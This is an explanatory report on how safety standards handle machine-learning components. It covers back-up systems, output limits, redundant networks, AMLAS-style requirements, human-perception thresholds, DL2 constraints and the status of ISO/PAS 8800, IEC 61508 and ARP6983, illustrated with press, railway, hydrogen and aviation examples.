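In clause 10, the subcommittee prefers a system that tolerates failures to one that relies only on better AI. One option is a back-up built without AI, which takes over when a monitor detects a problem. On the press, the back-up could simply cut the power. An engineer can specify that completely, but specifying when to switch is harder. A monitor can check for images unlike the training data, outputs outside known limits, or signs of uncertainty inside the network. But classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, so a monitor that relies on low confidence to detect problems will miss some failures.

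A conventional program can also keep the network's output within safe limits. Suppose a network chooses a warehouse robot's speed v, and the robot can brake at a = 2 metres per second squared. Ignoring reaction time, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so at a distance d from an obstacle its speed must stay below √(2ad). This limit is 2 metres per second at 1 metre and 1 metre per second at 25 centimetres. The program can enforce the limit whatever speed the network chooses, and engineers can verify the program in the usual way. The program must get d from a source other than the network, such as a laser scanner.

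CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* describes a similar design for trains, which the International Union of Railways presented in July 2025. A learned component proposes where the clear track is, and a rule-based controller checks the proposal against the track's gauge, parallelism and curvature. According to the company, safety then depends only on the controller. These checks can reject a track drawn in the wrong place, but geometry alone cannot prove that the track is clear, because the rails have the same gauge when someone is lying between them.

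Neither a back-up nor a limit solves the problem if only the learned component can detect the hazard. If workpieces the size of a hand pass through the press opening on every cycle, a back-up that stopped the press for anything of that size would stop production. A limit doesn't help either, because the network's only outputs are "stop" and "continue", and each is sometimes correct. To overrule the network, a supervisor would have to distinguish hands from other objects, and nobody could specify that distinction for the network.

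In that case developers can use several learned components and let them vote. In 2022 Egawa and Mariani presented this redundancy as the choice for cases with neither a back-up nor known limits. The published text is more permissive, with a note that any one of the three designs is sufficient. Redundancy helps only to the extent that the networks fail on different images. If two networks each miss 1 hand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they both miss 1 hand in a million. If the second network instead misses a tenth of the hands that the first misses, they both miss 1 in 10,000.

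The subcommittee suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors to make shared failures less likely. Changing only the random seed is unlikely to be enough, since the 50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained did similarly badly on pixelated photos. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) concluded from the performance data then available that a single learned channel cannot meet SIL 3 for driverless freight trains. They proposed two independent channels, with a voter that reports an obstacle if either channel does. They recommended conventional image processing for one channel, with two differently trained networks as the alternative.

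### A forecaster for hydrogen leaks

The case study *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) keeps AI out of the safety function. Its AI system forecasts how a hydrogen leak will spread while a ship is refuelling. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the sensors detect a flammable concentration, which starts at about 4% hydrogen in air. The AI system receives copies of the sensor readings and advises operators, who can slow the refuelling or increase ventilation before a shutdown becomes necessary.

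Seven small networks estimate the leak rate from the first ten seconds of readings. Their mean error was 0.052 grams per second, for leaks of up to 1.27 grams per second. A second model then predicts the concentration. Its mean error was 1.8 percentage points with the true leak rate and 2.5 points with the estimated rate, the only one available on a ship. The larger error is more than half of the 4% limit.

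The model also gives a range for each prediction. In four experiments that Flehmig and colleagues kept out of training, the 95% ranges contained 99% of the measured values. But the ranges were 12.8 points wide on average, so a single range can easily include both harmless and flammable concentrations. The data came from a 5.8-metre test channel, and the model would need retraining for a ship. Errors of this size would rule the model out as a safety function, but the shutdown does not depend on the model and has its own simple specification.

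Flehmig and colleagues place the forecaster at level D, where existing standards are enough and the AI may even continue learning in service. Level C seems more accurate, because ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the forecaster is meant to make emergency shutdowns rarer. Unlike at level D, a Class II forecaster at level C would need additional methods to make up for its missing specification.

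## Can requirements for a learned component be written after all?

Many safety engineers already write requirements for learned components. Most of these requirements state how well a component must perform, but not how it must reach its answers. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, describes an influential method for getting from a system's hazards to measurable requirements for a trained model.

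### From a hazard to a number

In one of their examples, a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian crossing. The safety analysis requires that, when the car is 50 metres away, its detector identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. This requirement would suit any kind of detector. Engineers then translate it into quantities they can measure on a network's output. For example, the box the network draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Other sample requirements are to locate a feature within 5 pixels of its true position and to detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The detector must also work in all the lighting the car will meet, whatever the person's pose.

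Data requirements follow from these, under four headings:

- Relevance: the camera in the images sits where it will sit on the car, which rules out aerial views.
- Completeness: the images include sunlight, cloud, headlights on rural roads and street lighting.
- Accuracy: annotators record a pedestrian's position as the edge of the body closest to the roadway.
- Balance: the data contain enough of each relevant group. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly (93.6%) from men.

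An engineer can follow this chain from the hazard to a particular set of images. Such requirements can also reflect how much harm an error does. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30, but a plain accuracy score counts them equally.

The weak point is the required figure, such as 0.93. AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk from the safety analysis of the whole system, and someone has to convert it into that figure. Suppose 0.93 means the detector misses a person in 7% of images, and the car fails to brake only after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.07⁵, or about 1.7 in a million. But if the detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100 in every image, the car fails to brake for at least 1 in 100, about 6,000 times as often, and the detector can still meet the 7% limit. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian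 Detection*, a study of the same kind of crossing, acknowledges that the relationship between system requirements and detailed machine-learning requirements is not always obvious.

Developers can at least follow a process for writing requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS, which calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence, to an emergency brake for pedestrians. Completing the paperwork doesn't prove that the requirements were the right ones, and none of them defines "person". Hawkins and colleagues conceded in 2021 that a credible, let alone complete, set of concrete safety requirements is "very hard to ..." in an open environment. In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (2025), Hawkins and Shahbeigi still warned that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not apply well to machine learning.

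### Human eyesight as the benchmark

Engineers can base a requirement on measured human performance instead of choosing a number. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a change to an image should not affect the network's decisions if it does not affect people's.

They first needed a way to measure the change. The same increase in brightness can wash out one photo and improve another, so the setting of the filter is a poor guide. They used

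Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing measure of image quality that equals 1 when nothing has been lost. If people cannot see the change, or if it improves the image, Δv is zero.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose between "car" and "not car". The main experiment applied eight kinds of change to photos from ImageNet, including frost, blur, noise and altered brightness. Each kind had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image, which gave 80,000 judgements.

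The team then looked for the Δv at which people began to do significantly worse. For frost, people's accuracy held up to a Δv of 0.84. Their consistency, meaning how often they gave the altered image the same answer as the original, held up to 0.91. Each threshold becomes a requirement that a computer can check. Up to 0.84, a network's accuracy on frosted images must be at least as high as on the originals. Up to 0.91, the network must give the same answers as on the originals as often as it does when the frost is barely noticeable, which can be checked without labels.

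None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. This failure is less serious for the ImageNet networks, none of which lost much more than half a point of accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% on the original images to 99.08% on noisy ones, a drop of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. A network passed only if its drop plus 1.645 standard deviations was zero or less. With that spread, ResNet-50 would have needed more than 100% accuracy on the noisy images, although a higher score would also have narrowed the spread. The losses were more serious on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, where they ranged from 0.8 to 8 points.

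The method takes little human time. The team estimates that people spent 1,000 seconds looking at altered images for each kind of change, compared with 600,000 seconds to label a training set of 100,000 images. The thresholds also stayed stable when the team recalculated them from random subsets of the ImageNet results. But they apply only to one task and one source of images. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy threshold for frost was 0.61.

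A network can also meet these requirements while giving wrong answers. In an example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet-50 correctly classifies one of three original photos and two of six altered ones, which satisfies the accuracy requirement. Likewise, the requirements would allow a press network that misses every wheelchair user in good light to keep missing them in poor light. Human eyesight determines the range of conditions in which the network must maintain its performance, but someone still has to decide how many misses are acceptable. Ordinary human performance would be a poor guide for a press, since the safety function exists because operators make mistakes.

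### Specifying in part

Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki, who both worked on the eyesight study, had earlier argued for incomplete specifications in *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications* (2019). Nobody can fully define a pedestrian, but people can write down some facts about pedestrians that developers can use at several points in their work.

The usefulness of a partial specification depends on its logical form. "Every pedestrian is less than three metres tall" is a necessary condition. A program can use it to reject a detection that is five metres tall, but not to find a person the network missed. Finding missed people requires a sufficient condition, such as "treat anything warm that moves in the zone as a person". On a press, this would catch many missed hands, but it would also stop the machine for a warm workpiece. Each sufficient condition therefore adds some safety but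 causes false stops, and a cautious enough set of them amounts to a conventional safety function.

Developers can also build such statements into training. *DL2*, by Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues (2019), which subclause 9.2.1 cites, presents one way to do this. DL2 is a system that turns a logical constraint into a penalty, which is zero if the constraint holds and positive if it does not. Training then reduces the penalty in the same way as any other loss. The main rules are:

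- "a is at most b" becomes max(a − b, 0).
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two penalties.
- "A or B" becomes their product, because the whole is satisfied as soon as one penalty is zero.

Suppose the press network gives a stop score of 0.8 when a hand is 300 millimetres from the die and 0.6 when it is 100 millimetres away. An engineer may not know the ideal score for either image, but the score should not fall as the hand approaches. The constraint is that the far score is at most the near score, and the penalty here is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The engineer might also rule out intermediate scores by requiring every score to be at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. A score of 0.5 then has a penalty of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a score of 0.95 has none.

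DL2 can also search for inputs that meet a stated condition, so an engineer can use it to look for images on which the network breaks a rule. Fischer and colleagues report that for a number of queries the search took seconds, even on a network as large as ResNet-50. A search that finds no such image does not prove that the rule always holds, and a small penalty during training does not guarantee that it holds for new images. The rules can only compare numbers that go into the network, arise inside it or come out of it. "Hand" is not one of those numbers, so for the rule about approaching hands, someone has to supply pairs of images that show the same hand at two distances.

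In *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, Rahimi (2019) proposes extracting a widely accepted description of a concept such as "pedestrian" and comparing the data set and the trained model with it. If the description includes wheelchairs and the data set contains none, the developers find the gap before training, but they won't find anything that is missing from the description too.

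### Is learning the cause?

Like Salay and colleagues, some researchers attribute the difficulty to the tasks people give to learned components. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2020) describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what its explicit specification covers. They trace it to the complexity of the environment and the system, and to the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A factory owner can tell a human lookout to stop the press if anyone gets too close, and rely on the lookout to know what "anyone" and "too close" mean. The gap appears when a machine takes over the job, whether or not it learned from data. AMLAS uses the same term and also emphasises the transfer of decisions from an accountable person.

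If the task is the cause, a network with an easily specified task should be easier to approve. A case described in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, is consistent with this. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation but gives engineers an independent way to work out a good answer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with the company on how to show that the network complies with existing rules. But Collins had deliberately chosen a low-stakes function in which the pilot makes the decision, and this choice may have mattered more than the clear specification.

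Learning still prevents a reviewer from following a requirement into the design. Engineers can check the altitude network's answers, but they can't trace a requirement to particular weights in that network or in the press network. When a tester lacks a test oracle, the cause is the task rather than learning.

Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, draws a more radical conclusion in *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering* (2020). He argues that a trained model is itself a kind of specification, which the training algorithm derives from data. On this view, checking a model means validating that it describes what people need, and it makes little sense to look for places where it violates its specification. A press network that misses kneeling people would then resemble a document that mistakenly requires the press to stop only for standing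 people.

This is a good reason to spend more effort on validation, but it is little help to an assessor, who cannot tell from a network's weights what the press must do.

*Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, the other paper that 9.2.1 cites, places the requirements in the training data. Banks and Ashmore, of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, derived nine areas in which developers need confidence in their training data from the methods engineers use to gain confidence in the requirements of conventional safety software.

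Banks and Ashmore's view and Kästner's lead to different treatment of the same mistake. Suppose the network continues the press cycle when it should stop for a kneeling person, even though the training image of this person is labelled correctly. If the data are the requirements, the network has failed verification and the developers should train it again. If the model is the specification, the image is evidence that the specification is wrong. Banks and Ashmore's view is more useful in practice because people can inspect and correct the labels before training. But the data cannot contain the whole requirement, since networks trained on the same data can behave differently on unfamiliar images.

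### What later standards ask for

The committees that followed TR 5469 have mostly kept written requirements. The table covers four documents. ISO/PAS 8800 is for road vehicles, and ISO/IEC TS 22440 succeeds TR 5469. IEC is preparing a third edition of IEC 61508. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a document for aviation, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE.

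| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Written requirements for the learned component | Written requirements for its data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 was a committee draft in April 2026 | Not clear from the public scope | Not clear from the public scope |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Final vote closed on 13 November 2026 | Yes, for the safety function | Left to TS 22440 for Class II |
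| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Yes | Yes |

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) has a clause on conformity, so a car maker can claim to meet it, which the purely informative TR 5469 does not allow. It builds on ISO 26262, which Salay and colleagues criticised for assuming a complete specification. ISO/PAS 8800 treats deriving safety requirements for the AI system and setting requirements for data sets as separate tasks.

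The 2025 draft of IEC 61508's software part requires developers to specify the software safety functions, according to *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page on which the British Standards Institution (BSI) invited comments. The draft of the general part covers Class I software directly, but Class II only in combination with the additional requirements of TS 22440, according to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The press network would therefore need a written specification, though perhaps only at the level of "stop within 30 milliseconds of a person entering the zone". TS 22440 would then have to cover everything needed to connect that requirement to the images.

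IEC (2026) has also gathered the traceability requirements for software into a single table that applies to the whole life cycle. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition of IEC 61508. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a project for the part of TS 22440 that contains the requirements. If that part appears after the new edition, IEC 61508 will refer makers of Class II components to requirements they can't yet buy.

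The aviation draft is more explicit about the learned component. Developers write functional requirements for a "machine learning constituent", the draft's term for one or more models and the data processing they need. They also set quality criteria for the data, then verify the data sets and the trained model against their requirements. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled data before they enter service. It also goes no higher than level C on aviation's scale of assurance levels, where A is the strictest. The committee had to deal with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, and the planned publication date has moved from June 2026 to the end of December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

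Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is uneasy about the draft because the draft focuses more on the development process than on the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its operational domain, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data. Most of these are performance requirements like those AMLAS produces. For completeness, applicants must cover the range of valid inputs with data in order "to define the intended behavior". The FAA therefore asks for written requirements but still relies on the data to supply part of their content.
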